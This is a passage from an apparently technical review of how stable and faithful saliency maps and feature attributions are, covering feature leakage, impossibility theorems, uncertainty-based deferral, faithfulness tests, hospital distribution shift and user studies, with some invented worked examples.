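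Differences between models can account for much of the spread in explanations. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) studied gradient boosting, which builds a model from many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. The experiment used strongly correlated features and crossed seven samples of tabular data with seven random seeds for the model. The choice of model accounted for 40.6 per cent of the variance in feature importance, and the choice of data for 37.6 per cent. Averaging the explanations of independently trained models cut the model's share to 16.2 per cent. The average is more reproducible, but it may not describe any single model.

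Someone studying the data instead of one classifier has a single target, the relationship between image and label. Even then, models can agree and still share an error, as Marx and colleagues found with their refitted regressions.

### Stable maps that mislead

The simplest counterexample is the constant map, which is perfectly stable however wrong it is, as *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (2019) points out. But stability and faithfulness don't always conflict. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) cites a proof that smoothing can increase faithfulness under some assumptions.

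Some real methods come close to the constant map. On ViT-B/16, attention rollout was the most stable method that Nishankar and colleagues tested, but it located objects hardly better than a random map. Poor localisation does not by itself show that a map is unfaithful to the network. Guided Backpropagation's maps vary little across ensembles, possibly because the method depends only weakly on a network's late layers.

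A map can also be stable and faithful to the model but still mislead people about the data. Suppose a lesion pixel $x_1$ is the sum of a disease signal and the lighting, and a background pixel $x_2$ contains only the lighting. The best score for the disease is $x_1-x_2$, and its gradient is (1, −1). The background pixel looks as important as the lesion pixel, though it has no statistical association with the disease. Statisticians call it a suppressor variable because the model uses it to remove noise from another variable. Every well-trained linear model would learn these weights, so retraining would not reveal the problem.

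Comparing several saliency methods wouldn't necessarily reveal this bias either. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists gradients, Integrated Gradients, SHAP, LIME and LRP among the methods that assign importance to suppressors. Methods that share a bias can produce common themes, which weakens the argument in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) that robust interpretations should generally be faithful and reveal common themes people can rely on.

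### Gradients that mark empty regions

*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) introduces BlockMNIST, a data set in which the part of each image that determines the class is known. Each image has two blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a square pattern that is the same for both classes. The digit is equally likely to be at the top or the bottom.

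A ResNet-18 and a small fully connected network both classified 99.99 per cent of test images correctly. Blanking the square pattern left almost every prediction unchanged, so the networks were relying on the digit. Their gradient maps still highlighted both the digit and the square pattern.

Shah and colleagues suspected that the gradient also marks places where other training images have useful features, an effect they call feature leakage. To test this, they trained new networks on images with the digit always at the top. The gradient maps then highlighted the digit and suppressed the square pattern, as expected if leakage was the cause.

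They also prove that leakage can occur in a simplified version of the task, where each image has $d$ blocks and the class signal appears in one block chosen at random from the first half. In this setting, training an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer leads to a maximum-margin classifier. At least one such classifier has a gradient of equal size on every block in the first half and zero on the rest. With ten blocks, five have equal gradients but only one contains the signal, so four-fifths of the total gradient size is on blocks without it.

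This error is a bias, and the map would not vary in a way that reveals it. The theorem holds for every image from the distribution, whatever its random noise, so a map with one score per block would be the same for all of them. If several training runs produced this classifier, the map would also be the same across the ensemble.

Whether the gradient is wrong depends on what question the map is meant to answer. The gradient correctly gives the effect of a tiny change to each pixel, and a network that detects digits in both places may well respond to a change in either. The map is misleading only if someone reads it as showing which part of this picture determined the class. Bias is the distance from the true answer, so it has no definite value until someone specifies the question.

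Shah and colleagues used a test called DiffROAR on ordinary images, where the correct saliency map is unknown. They kept only the pixels with the largest gradients in each image, trained a new network on the resulting images, and measured its accuracy. They then did the same with the pixels that had the smallest gradients and subtracted the second accuracy from the first. A random ranking of pixels would give a difference of zero on average.

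The difference was negative for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 on a ten-class version of ImageNet whenever less than 40 per cent of the pixels remained, meaning that pixels with small gradients were more useful for classification than those with large ones. But the difference was positive for a fully connected network on street-view house numbers. One weakness of the test is that a retrained network can use information that the original network ignored.

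Adversarially trained networks did much better. Their gradients highlighted only the digit in BlockMNIST, and their DiffROAR scores were positive in most settings. Bansal and colleagues had found that such networks also have far more stable gradient maps. Adversarial training can therefore improve both the stability and the accuracy of these maps. But because it does so by changing the classifier, this doesn't mean that an ordinary network's more stable maps are its more accurate ones.

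### What the impossibility theorems cover

Bilodeau and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask whether a user can answer a yes-or-no question about a model from its attributions. Their main theorem covers methods, such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP, that are complete (the scores add up to the change in output) and linear (the attribution of a sum of models is the sum of their attributions). If the class of possible models is rich enough, no rule based on such attributions is guaranteed to beat random guessing.

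Two models with one input each show how this can happen. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1. Model A rises steadily from 0 to 1, so its slope at the input is 1. Model B rises from 0 to 2 at the halfway point and then falls steadily to 1, so its slope at the input is −2. Integrated Gradients gives the input a score of 1 in both models, because completeness depends only on the outputs at the endpoints. The user wants to know whether increasing the input slightly would raise the output. It would for A but not for B, and the score is the same for both.

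The same example shows why a low spread wouldn't help. In an ensemble containing equal numbers of models A and B, every attribution would be 1, so the spread would be zero even though the models disagree about the effect of a small change.

The theorem shows only that these methods can fail, not that they fail on a typical network. It also requires a class of models that includes functions with enough bends between the baseline and the input, a condition neural networks easily meet. The plain gradient isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't cover it, and the gradient is the right tool for questions about very small changes. In experiments on image data, however, all the methods that Bilodeau and colleagues tested were close to random guessing. They recommend defining the question precisely and then answering it by running the model repeatedly on altered inputs.

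*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) also proves an impossibility result, but with very simple functions and one group of correlated features. The product $x_1x_2$, with both inputs at 1, illustrates the kind of difficulty. Setting either input or both to 0 lowers the output by 1. If each input gets a score of 1, the scores add up to 2, which overstates the effect of setting both to 0. If each gets ½, the scores understate the effect of setting one to 0. A single score for the pair avoids this conflict, and the paper proves a positive result for such grouped attributions.

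### The best evidence for trust

Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026), in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, provide the strongest evidence that uncertainty can identify poor explanations. They measure predictive uncertainty, not the spread of maps, using the variance of the predicted probability across members for an ensemble and 50 dropout passes for a neural network. They propose computing this uncertainty before generating any explanation, then either deferring the most uncertain inputs or sending them to a more thorough method.

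This can save a lot of computing time. If an uncertainty estimate takes 50 model runs and a LIME explanation takes 5,000, deferring half of the inputs reduces the total to 51 per cent of the runs needed to explain every input.

Most of the evidence comes from four tabular data sets on wine quality, dry beans, rice varieties and protein location in *E. coli*. Mikriukov and colleagues trained five kinds of model, perturbed the inputs and compared the feature rankings before and after. For most combinations of model and explanation method, the average stability of the rankings fell as average uncertainty rose. The link was weaker for the small *E. coli* set and when the perturbation shuffled features between samples.

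They then tested whether uncertainty can distinguish individual inputs with stable explanations from those with unstable ones. Using a random forest, which averages many decision trees, they divided the test samples for wine, beans and rice into thirds by uncertainty and drew 50 from each third. They added the same levels of noise to each group and compared the SHAP rankings. On all three data sets, the explanations were most stable in the least uncertain group and much less stable in the most uncertain group. Because all the groups received the same noise, this is good evidence that uncertainty is related to stability for individual inputs.

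The deferral test used 500 samples at ten noise levels, giving 5,000 cases per data set. An explanation counted as stable if its rank correlation (Kendall's tau) with the explanation for the clean sample was at least 0.7. The table shows the effect of deferring the most uncertain half of the cases. The starting rates follow from the published precision and recall.

| Data set | Stable before deferral | Stable in the half kept | Share of all stable explanations kept |
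|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | about 64% | 73.5% | 57.0% |
| Dry beans | about 81% | 99.6% | 61.4% |
| Rice | about 88% | 100% | 57.0% |

The results for beans and rice are impressive, but most of their explanations were already stable, and the method deferred about 40 per cent of the stable ones along with the unstable ones. Pooling the noise levels may also have made the separation look sharper, because stronger noise both raises uncertainty and makes explanations less stable. The method could therefore succeed partly by detecting the noisiest inputs.

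Deferral helped less with a neural network and LIME. Deferring half the inputs raised average stability from 0.635 to 0.692 for beans and from 0.751 to 0.811 for rice, but lowered it from 0.747 to 0.725 for wine. Mikriukov and colleagues call the wine result nearly constant and attribute it to noisy labels, which make the uncertainty similar for all samples.

To test faithfulness, they took 50 samples each from the least uncertain, the most uncertain and a random group. They set the one to five features with the highest SHAP scores to typical values and measured the squared change in the log-odds, which is log(p/(1 − p)) for a class with probability p. The change was much larger for the least uncertain samples, so they conclude that the explanations for those samples are more faithful.

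A simpler explanation for that result is that confident predictions have more room to change. Suppose the log-odds are 6 for one sample and 0.2 for another, and SHAP correctly identifies the features responsible for half of each value. Removing them changes the log-odds by 3 and 0.1, so the squared changes are 9 and 0.01. The explanations are equally good, but the first looks 900 times better. Removing the same number of randomly chosen features from each sample would have provided a control.

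A further experiment added pure noise features to the data and retrained the models. For the least uncertain samples, a larger share of the SHAP scores went to the original features. This may be because explanations are better when uncertainty is low, but it is also consistent with explanations that are faithful for every sample. An overfitted model may really use noise features for uncertain samples, and a faithful explanation should then give those features part of the score.

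Even a sound link between predictive uncertainty and faithfulness wouldn't show that stable maps are faithful. For example, if uncertainty had a correlation of −0.6 with both stability and faithfulness, the correlation between stability and faithfulness could be anywhere from −0.28 to 1.

### A perfect correlation between averages

There is much less evidence on images. Mikriukov and colleagues trained one small CNN to distinguish healthy tomato leaves from leaves with two diseases. They added noise to 100 test images at seven levels, starting from zero. At each level, they calculated the average dropout uncertainty across the images and the average SSIM between the clean and noisy saliency maps. The rank correlation between the two sets of averages was −1.0 for both Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad.

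The correlation shows that average uncertainty rose and average similarity fell with each increase in noise. Since noise causes both changes, anything else that rises steadily with noise, including the noise level itself, would have produced the same correlation. For Integrated Gradients, each map at zero noise is also compared with itself, so its SSIM is automatically the highest possible.

The averages say nothing about which images have stable maps, as two invented images make clear:

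| Noise level | Uncertainty, image A | Uncertainty, image B | SSIM, image A | SSIM, image B | Average uncertainty | Average SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.025 | 0.7 |
| Medium | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.035 | 0.6 |
| High | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.045 | 0.5 |

The averages again have a correlation of −1.0, but at every noise level image B has both the higher uncertainty and the more stable map. Deferring the more uncertain image would therefore discard the better map.

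The study shows a few example leaves. At the highest noise level, the SSIM was above 0.47 for those with very low uncertainty and about 0.3 for those with high uncertainty. This difference is in the expected direction, but a few selected images can't establish how well uncertainty ranks all 100. The study didn't test whether the image maps were faithful, so its conclusion that uncertainty predicts explanation quality on images goes beyond its evidence.

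Woerl and colleagues, however, found no correlation between the quality of a prediction and the reproducibility of its map across retrained networks. With language models, the relationship can even be reversed. *Investigating the Impact of Model Instability on Explanations and Uncertainty* (2024) tested five models on three text-classification data sets and compared their saliency maps with the words that people had marked as important.

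The study correlated uncertainty with this human agreement across individual texts, using only correct predictions. On a hate speech dataset, the correlations were between 0.21 and 0.57 for unaltered texts, so maps tended to agree better with people when predictions were more uncertain. The correlations were also positive, at 0.18 to 0.25, on tweets labelled by sentiment. On film reviews, the correlations with dropout uncertainty were all negative, between −0.07 and −0.38, once the study included altered texts. Agreement with people measures plausibility, not faithfulness, and only 62 film reviews had the necessary annotations. Even so, the results show that a map can be plausible when uncertainty is high.

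### Why faithfulness is a shaky yardstick

Testing whether low-spread maps are more faithful requires a measure of faithfulness, and the usual measures have serious problems. Nishankar and colleagues used faithfulness correlation. They replaced random sets of pixels, recorded how much the class score fell each time, and correlated the falls with the total saliency of the replaced pixels. A faithful map should have a clearly positive correlation.

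The average correlations across all their methods and networks lay between −0.072 and 0.085. A test of whether some methods consistently ranked above others across the eight networks gave $p=0.57$, so the measure couldn't distinguish them. The methods may still differ in faithfulness, because the measurement for each image was very noisy. Its standard deviation across images was about 0.23. With 20 random sets per image, sampling alone would produce the same standard deviation if the true correlation were zero ($1/\sqrt{19}\approx0.23$).

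Two settings may have made this problem worse. Each set contained only 224 of the image's 50,176 pixels, less than half a per cent, so removing it may hardly have changed the score. Nishankar and colleagues also took the absolute values of all the maps first. This makes a pixel that counts against the class look as if it supports the class, although removing that pixel raises the score.

Their other measure, the faithfulness estimate, removes pixels in larger steps. It came closer to separating the methods, with $p=0.011$, or 0.055 after correction for testing five measures. But it was inconsistent between networks. Grad-CAM scored 0.229 on ResNet-50 and −0.093 on MaxViT-S.

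The result of a patch-removal test can depend as much on how patches are removed as on the saliency map. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, studied a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They removed patches from 116 test scans in order of saliency and measured the area under the curve of the model's confidence, using four removal methods. Three painted over the patch with a fixed value. The fourth, attention masking, stops the transformer from attending to the patch, so the patch no longer enters the computation.

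The table shows deletion scores for some of the methods; lower is better. Gradient Attention Rollout weights the attention matrices by their gradients. HiResCAM is a version of Grad-CAM that multiplies gradients and activations position by position without averaging the gradients first.

| Order of removal | Black | Darkest value in the scan | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
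| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, no method is much better than a random order, and HiResCAM is slightly worse. With attention masking, all three methods are clearly better than a random order. The black and white values lay far outside the range of the scans, so the model was probably reacting to the strange patches as well as to the missing tissue. Poolpol and colleagues emphasise that the ranking of methods also changes, but the change in how much the methods outperform a random order is more convincing, because the confidence intervals of the top two overlap in every column.

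They prefer attention masking because it removes the patch completely and separates the methods more widely. The first reason is good, but the second is weaker because a test can separate methods by the wrong property. Attention masking also works only for transformers, so it can't serve as a common test for transformers and CNNs.

The deletion score also depends on whether a map is specific to the class. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged the Grad-CAM maps over the three classes, using absolute gradients, the score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475. Ordinary attention rollout, which gives the same map for every class, scored 0.413. Comparing rollout with normal Grad-CAM therefore partly tests whether a method uses the class being explained. Rollout also scored much better than a random order in this test, although it localised poorly on photographs.

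A good faithfulness score doesn't identify a single correct map either. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout had similar scores but produced noticeably different maps for scans without lesions. All these results come from one model with an accuracy of 57 per cent, so the rankings may not hold elsewhere. The dependence on the replacement is a more general concern. *Explainable AI needs formalization* raises another, listing pixel flipping, the family of tests that includes deletion, among the procedures that assign importance to suppressor variables.

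A user who only wants to know whether the highlighted region is enough to preserve the prediction can use the conformal method of Alkhatib and Lowry, which addresses that question directly, instead of inferring the answer from the spread.

### A test on individual images

Testing whether the images with the lowest spread also have the most accurate maps would settle the matter. *Selective Explanations* (2024) provides a precedent for text and tabular data. It uses uncertainty measures to find inputs for which a fast, trained explainer gives poor results, then improves those explanations with a slower method. But a fast explainer can match a slow one without either being faithful to the model, so the image test needs a stricter standard of quality than agreement between explainers.

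The test could run as follows:

1. Choose images for which the relevant region is known, such as BlockMNIST or photographs that combine two objects when only one determines the label. Confirm that the classifier ignores the other region by replacing it and checking that the score stays the same.
2. For each clean image, compute the spread of the maps, using $U$, one minus the average correlation between pairs of maps. Record the highest softmax probability and the dropout uncertainty too. Keep spread under input noise separate from spread across networks.
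3. Measure the error of the map for the classifier under study, for instance the share of its total score that falls on the irrelevant region.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between spread and error across the images, with the noise level fixed.
5. Repeat the test with several classifiers and saliency methods, and on ordinary photographs with at least two ways of replacing pixels.

A hundred images would be too few. If the observed correlation were 0.2, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 0 to 0.38. With 500 images, it would run from 0.11 to 0.28.

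On ordinary photographs, faithfulness also has to be measured precisely for each image. Suppose true faithfulness correlations vary between images with a standard deviation of 0.05, and each measurement uses 20 random sets of pixels. Even if spread tracked faithfulness perfectly, measurement noise would reduce the observed correlation between them to a magnitude of about 0.2. With 2,000 sets per image, it would be about 0.9.

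A risk-coverage curve would show whether the relationship between a map's spread and its error is strong enough to be useful. Coverage is the share of cases accepted, and risk is the error rate among them. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) uses these curves to evaluate models that can decline to answer scientific questions. For saliency maps, one would accept the images with the lowest spread first and plot the average map error among accepted images as coverage grows.

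Suppose four maps have errors of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6. If spread ranks them correctly, the average error is 0.10 for the first map, 0.15 for the first two, 0.20 for the first three and 0.30 for all four. A random order would average 0.30 at every coverage, and the reverse order would start at 0.60. The area under the curve of average error against coverage summarises the result, and lower values are better.

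Ranking maps by spread would have to give a lower error curve than both a random order and a ranking of the same images by their highest softmax probability, which takes a single run of the classifier. If the softmax ranking gives an equally low curve, computing dozens of maps adds nothing to the decision about which ones to accept. If the average error is still high among the few maps with the lowest spread, at the left end of the curve, the method has a bias that no uncertainty threshold will remove.

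## Reporting a map with its uncertainty and deciding whether to use it

A risk-coverage curve shows whether spread is a useful guide to map quality. Turning that into a decision about one image takes several choices, and the order matters because a late choice can undo an earlier one. The following order works for most maps:

1. Write down the question, including the class, any contrast class, and whether it concerns one deployed classifier or the data behind it.
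2. Name the source of variation. An audit of one classifier calls for input noise at a stated scale, while a claim about the data calls for retrained networks.
3. Fix the scaling and the handling of signs before averaging. Keep the signs. Divide each retrained network's map by its own length, unless overall strength matters to the question, but divide maps of noisy copies by the length of the clean map. For a vision transformer, record the array, block and other settings too.
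4. Choose the number of samples from the precision the decision needs, allowing for a cost per map that can differ 400-fold between methods.
5. Show the mean and the spread side by side in the same units, with the number of samples and the colour scale.
6. Plot map quality against the share of maps kept on held-out images, and set a threshold from the curve.
7. Use the map if its spread is clearly below the threshold, recompute it if the estimate is too rough to tell, and otherwise withhold it.

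Step 5 is easy to get wrong. Chen and colleagues draw their maps in cividis, a colour scale that is a good choice because colour-blind readers can follow it. But they also rescale each displayed map to run from 0 to 1, which hides how large the spread is, as it does in a VOICE map. Using the same fixed scale for all spread maps avoids this.

### How many samples

If the scores are roughly normal, a standard deviation estimated from $T$ samples has a relative error of about $1/\sqrt{2(T-1)}$. The last column gives the 95 per cent interval for the true standard deviation when the estimate is 1.

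| Samples | Relative error | Interval for the true standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35% | 0.60 to 2.87 |
| 10 | 24% | 0.69 to 1.83 |
| 20 | 16% | 0.76 to 1.46 |
| 50 | 10% | 0.84 to 1.25 |

With five samples, the standard deviations of two unrelated pixels have to differ by a factor of about 3.1 before sampling error becomes an unlikely explanation, compared with 1.33 for 50 samples. Five networks are therefore enough to identify the most variable regions, but too few for a detailed map of the spread. Scores that jump at kinks need more samples than the table gives.

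### One image from raw maps to a decision

All the numbers in this example are invented. The photograph shows a husky on snow, and the question is which regions networks trained on this data set use to tell huskies from wolves, so the source of variation is retraining. Each of five networks gives an Integrated Gradients map of $S_{\text{husky}}-S_{\text{wolf}}$, which is summed within each of four regions to keep the arithmetic short.

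| Network | Muzzle | Ears | Snow | Sky | Length of the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| 2 | 16 | 8 | −8 | 4 | 20 |
| 3 | 9 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 10 |
| 4 | 7 | 5 | −5 | 1 | 10 |
| 5 | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 10 |

Dividing each map by its length gives these summaries:

| | Muzzle | Ears | Snow | Sky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.78 | 0.46 | −0.02 | 0.14 |
| Standard deviation | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.05 |

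Step 3 changes the result in two ways. Without the division, the strong scores of network 2 would raise the muzzle's standard deviation from 11 to 40 per cent of its mean. If the software took absolute values first, the snow would have a mean of 0.34 and a standard deviation of 0.15. It would then look moderately important and about as reliable as the ears, even though it counts towards "husky" in three networks and towards "wolf" in two.

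The overall spread $U$, one minus the average correlation between pairs of maps, is 0.26. To judge whether that is too high, the user needs a curve from other images. Suppose it comes from 500 held-out two-object photographs, and each map's error is again the share of its total absolute score that falls on the irrelevant object. Before looking at the curve, the user decides to accept an average error of 0.15.

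| Share of maps kept | Largest $U$ kept | Average error, lowest $U$ first | Average error, highest softmax probability first | Average error, random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| 40% | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Here the spread works better than the softmax probability, so it is worth computing. Keeping 60 per cent of the maps meets the target, so the threshold is 0.22. If the errors of the 300 kept maps have a standard deviation of 0.15, the 95 per cent interval for their average is 0.113 to 0.147, which is still within the target. The user chose the threshold by looking at the first held-out set, so they should confirm the figure on a second one.

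The maps that pass have an average error of 0.13, but those between the 40 and 60 per cent marks have an average error of 0.19, since $(60\times0.13-40\times0.10)/20=0.19$. Someone who needs each map to be good, not just the collection, should apply the target to this second figure and stop at 40 per cent.

The husky's $U$ of 0.26 is above the threshold, but it comes from only five networks. Leaving out one network at a time gives values between 0.24 and 0.27, and applying the jackknife formula to them gives a standard error of about 0.03. The threshold is less than 1.5 standard errors away, so the right decision is to recompute $U$ with more networks. The expected value of $U$ doesn't depend on the number of networks, so the same threshold applies to the larger ensemble. Suppose 15 more networks bring $U$ to 0.28 with a standard error of 0.015. The user then withholds the heatmap and reports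 that the networks disagree about the snow.

*Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) also proposes replacing the map with a short statement. When epistemic uncertainty is high, its method rejects the attribution and tells the user that the model lacks training. That wording is too specific for the husky example, because networks can also disagree when the data are plentiful but two regions always appear together.

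Recomputing with a slower saliency method is riskier than adding samples. *Selective Explanations* keeps the fast explanation when its uncertainty is below a threshold. The threshold is a quantile of uncertainty on calibration data, so the user chooses what share of inputs keep the fast explanation. On four text and tabular data sets, keeping only the more certain half reduced the average squared error, for example from 0.014 to 0.003 on census records and from 0.11 to 0.07 on restaurant reviews. For the less certain inputs, replacing the fast explanation with a sampled one increased the error whenever the sampled one was less accurate. A weighted average of the two, with weights fitted on the calibration data, reduced the error even then.

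No threshold will help if the uncertainty is nearly the same for every image. Mikriukov and colleagues check for this with the coefficient of variation of the uncertainty across inputs. Their deferral rule worked well on some tabular data. The choice of quality score matters just as much. Poolpol and colleagues found that the ranking of saliency methods changed with how they removed patches, so the user should choose one removal method before drawing the curve.

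### When the images change

A threshold set on held-out images applies only to similar images. If a new camera adds noise and raises every $U$, the share of maps below 0.22 might fall from 60 to 30 per cent, which the user would notice. $U$ could also stay the same while the maps get worse, and the user would then need labelled images from the new source to detect the problem. Raising the threshold until it keeps 60 per cent of maps again fixes only the first problem.

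A study of chest X-rays shows that such rules can transfer badly to new hospitals. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained a CNN (DenseNet-121) and a ViT-B/16 on images from one American hospital, then tested them there, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. The first failure was in the classifiers' own decision thresholds. At Stanford, DenseNet-121 still ranked patients with fluid in the lungs (edema) above most others, but at the old threshold it detected only 0.8 per cent of them, compared with 42.4 per cent at the training hospital.

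They then asked whether the saliency map could help identify which positive findings were false. They measured enrichment, the share of the map's score inside the chest divided by the chest's share of the image. For DenseNet-121 at the training hospital, findings with higher enrichment were slightly more likely to be wrong than others with the same confidence, so a detector fitted there gave enrichment a negative weight. In Hanoi the relationship was reversed, and including enrichment made the detector worse. Refitting the detector with local labels corrected the weight's sign but brought no clear improvement for positive findings.

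Confidence transferred to Hanoi better than map enrichment did. In Hanoi, 56.6 per cent of DenseNet-121's positive findings were false. Keeping the half with the largest margin above the decision threshold reduced this to 42.1 per cent, while keeping the half with the most enriched maps reduced it to 50.3 per cent. At the training hospital, selecting by enrichment raised the share of false findings from 63.6 to 64.8 per cent.

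Differences in the mix of diseases probably caused much of the reversal. Within a single finding, enrichment was close to useless at both hospitals, but the hospitals differed in which findings the network reported and how often each was wrong. Anyone setting a threshold on spread should therefore draw the curve separately for each common class. Chapagai and colleagues' result shows that a rule learned at one hospital needs labelled cases from the next, but not that spread fails in the same way, because they measured where a map concentrates rather than how much it varies.

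A Grad-CAM map from DenseNet-121 is weak evidence that the network's decision is wrong. Before Grad-CAM discards negative values, the map's scores add up to the class score, apart from a constant and a scaling factor. A confident mistake therefore produces high scores somewhere in the map, just as a correct decision does.

### Using uncertainty to choose the regions

A method can also use uncertainty while building a map, instead of using it to filter finished maps. *Uncertainty-Aware Subset Selection for Robust Visual Explainability under Distribution Shifts* (Gupta, Prasad and Ramakrishnan, December 2025) adds an uncertainty term to a method that divides the image into regions and repeatedly selects the one that most improves a combined score. The score's original terms reward regions that differ from one another, match the class and jointly matter to the prediction.

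The new term tests how the network responds when its weights change. For each layer $\ell$, the method adds random noise to the weights $\theta_\ell$:

$$\tilde\theta_\ell=\theta_\ell+\alpha\,\sigma_\ell\,u(x)\,\varepsilon_\ell$$

Here $\sigma_\ell$ is the standard deviation of the layer's weights, $\varepsilon_\ell$ is standard normal noise, $\alpha$ sets the overall scale, and $u(x)$ grows as the image's features move away from the training average. The method records the size of the gradient at every layer, averages over several noisy networks, and measures how far the result lies from the values for training images. It then scales this distance to between 0 and 1 within a batch and subtracts the scaled distance from 1 to get a confidence score.

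The main test used a bird-species classifier trained on the CUB data set. The table compares the earlier and new selection methods for two ways of dividing the image into superpixels, SEEDS and SLICO. Higher insertion scores and lower deletion scores are better.

| Test images | Insertion, SEEDS | Insertion, SLICO | Deletion, SEEDS | Deletion, SLICO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB birds | 0.666 → 0.699 | 0.725 → 0.737 | 0.024 → 0.029 | 0.027 → 0.027 |
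| Other North American birds | 0.450 → 0.511 | 0.523 → 0.556 | 0.016 → 0.015 | 0.017 → 0.016 |
| CIFAR-100 without animals | 0.322 → 0.355 | 0.311 → 0.349 | 0.030 → 0.029 | 0.026 → 0.026 |
| Distorted CUB birds | 0.320 → 0.331 | 0.368 → 0.380 | 0.017 → 0.017 | 0.018 → 0.017 |

Insertion improved everywhere, and deletion hardly changed except with SEEDS on the familiar birds, where it became 20 per cent worse. Most of the robustness gap remains, although Gupta and colleagues say that the method closes it. With SLICO, the difference in insertion between CUB and the other North American birds shrank only from 0.202 to 0.182.

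The results for object detection were more mixed. With Grounding DINO, a model that finds objects from a text description, insertion rose in all eight comparisons, but deletion worsened in seven. On CIFAR-100 with SEEDS, insertion rose from 0.069 to 0.131, while deletion worsened from 0.032 to 0.094. Choosing regions this way may therefore find enough evidence for a detection but miss other evidence that supports it.

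The method doesn't measure how uncertain the final map is. Its confidence score describes the network's response to an image with some regions masked, and because the scores are scaled within a batch, the least unusual item gets full confidence even if every item is unusual. Choosing better regions also doesn't help when a bird classifier is shown a bicycle. None of the available classes is right, so the user should withhold the map.

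### A proposal for healthcare

Salvi, Seoni and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability and uncertainty*, propose that medical systems report the repeatability of the saliency map with every prediction, and consider declining to predict when repeatability is low, even when the classifier is confident. They recommend using altered copies of the input to represent noise in the data, and dropout or ensembles to represent uncertainty about the model.

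Their image example is a ResNet-50 that sorts brain MRI scans into three kinds of tumour and no tumour. They made 20 Grad-CAM maps per scan with dropout and correlated them with the ordinary map. The average rank correlation was 0.76 ± 0.08 for correct predictions and 0.54 ± 0.12 for wrong ones. If those are standard deviations and the values are roughly normal, a cut-off at 0.65 would reject about 8 per cent of correct predictions and accept 18 per cent of wrong ones. A similar measure on heart recordings (ECGs) separated the groups well when the alteration imitated patient movement (0.85 for correct, 0.46 for wrong), but less well with Gaussian noise (0.98 and 0.87).

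These figures are promising for catching wrong predictions, and they concern spread directly, unlike the enrichment measure. But Salvi and colleagues illustrate the idea on one set of scans and don't measure how well the softmax probability would catch the same errors. They acknowledge that a network can consistently locate the right region and still misclassify it. Their position paper didn't test the idea with clinicians, so its claim that the combination could reduce over-reliance is still a hypothesis.

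### What readers do with the uncertainty

Chiaburu, Haußer and Bießmann (2024), in their review *Uncertainty in XAI*, found few studies that show people an explanation's uncertainty along with the explanation. *Understanding Uncertainties In Explainable AI*, a later review, finds that research seldom follows uncertainty all the way from the data to a human decision. The existing studies mostly use tables, text or outlines of organs, so they are indirect evidence about saliency maps.

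In the closest experiment, *Show or Suppress?* (Wang, Zhang and Lim, 2021) analysed 131 online participants who accepted or rejected wines using a model's score and the contribution of each chemical measurement. Showing the uncertainty of those contributions made participants about 20 per cent slower (18.3 seconds per wine instead of 15.3) and did not significantly change how many decisions they got right. Shifting credit away from uncertain measurements raised the number of correct decisions from 12.6 to 13.9 out of 15.

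Suppression looks like the better design, but the model's advice was good in every trial. The experiment therefore could not show whether people reject a bad explanation when they see that it is uncertain, which is the main benefit one would hope for. Moving credit between pixels would also make a saliency map less faithful if the classifier did use the uncertain pixels. Readers may pick whichever end of a wide interval they prefer. In interviews before the experiment, one participant disagreed with a contribution of −0.1, noticed that its uncertainty was 1.0, and added 1 to her estimate to match what she already believed.

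Other measured effects are small or hard to interpret:

- In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts classified blood cells with a model's prediction and uncertainty score in view. They agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. There was no comparison without the score, so it may still have helped.
- In *Impact of deep learning model uncertainty on manual corrections to auto-segmentation* (2025), three of four radiation oncologists corrected outlines of the prostate area and rectum one to two minutes faster per patient with an uncertainty map. Speed is useful only if the outlines are as good.
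- *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) tested counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have to change for the model to decide differently. People relied on the model more when these gave ranges of values, but the effect vanished when the study hid key features. More reliance is an improvement only when the model is right.

Two studies measured people's stated views. In *The effect of explainable AI and uncertainty quantification* (2025), 131 medical students said that explanations and uncertainty made AI more usable, but they wanted both expressed in clinically relevant terms. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that explaining a language model's uncertainty did not change people's confidence in their decisions (5.78 out of 7 with or without it) or how much they said they relied on the model.

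People's opinions of an uncertainty map can also differ from how they use it. One of the four oncologists did not find the map helpful, yet it influenced that doctor's corrections the most. The paper on these four doctors also cites one study in which oncologists preferred a rainbow colour scale and another that found a preference for marking each point as either certain or uncertain. Neither preference shows which display leads to better decisions.

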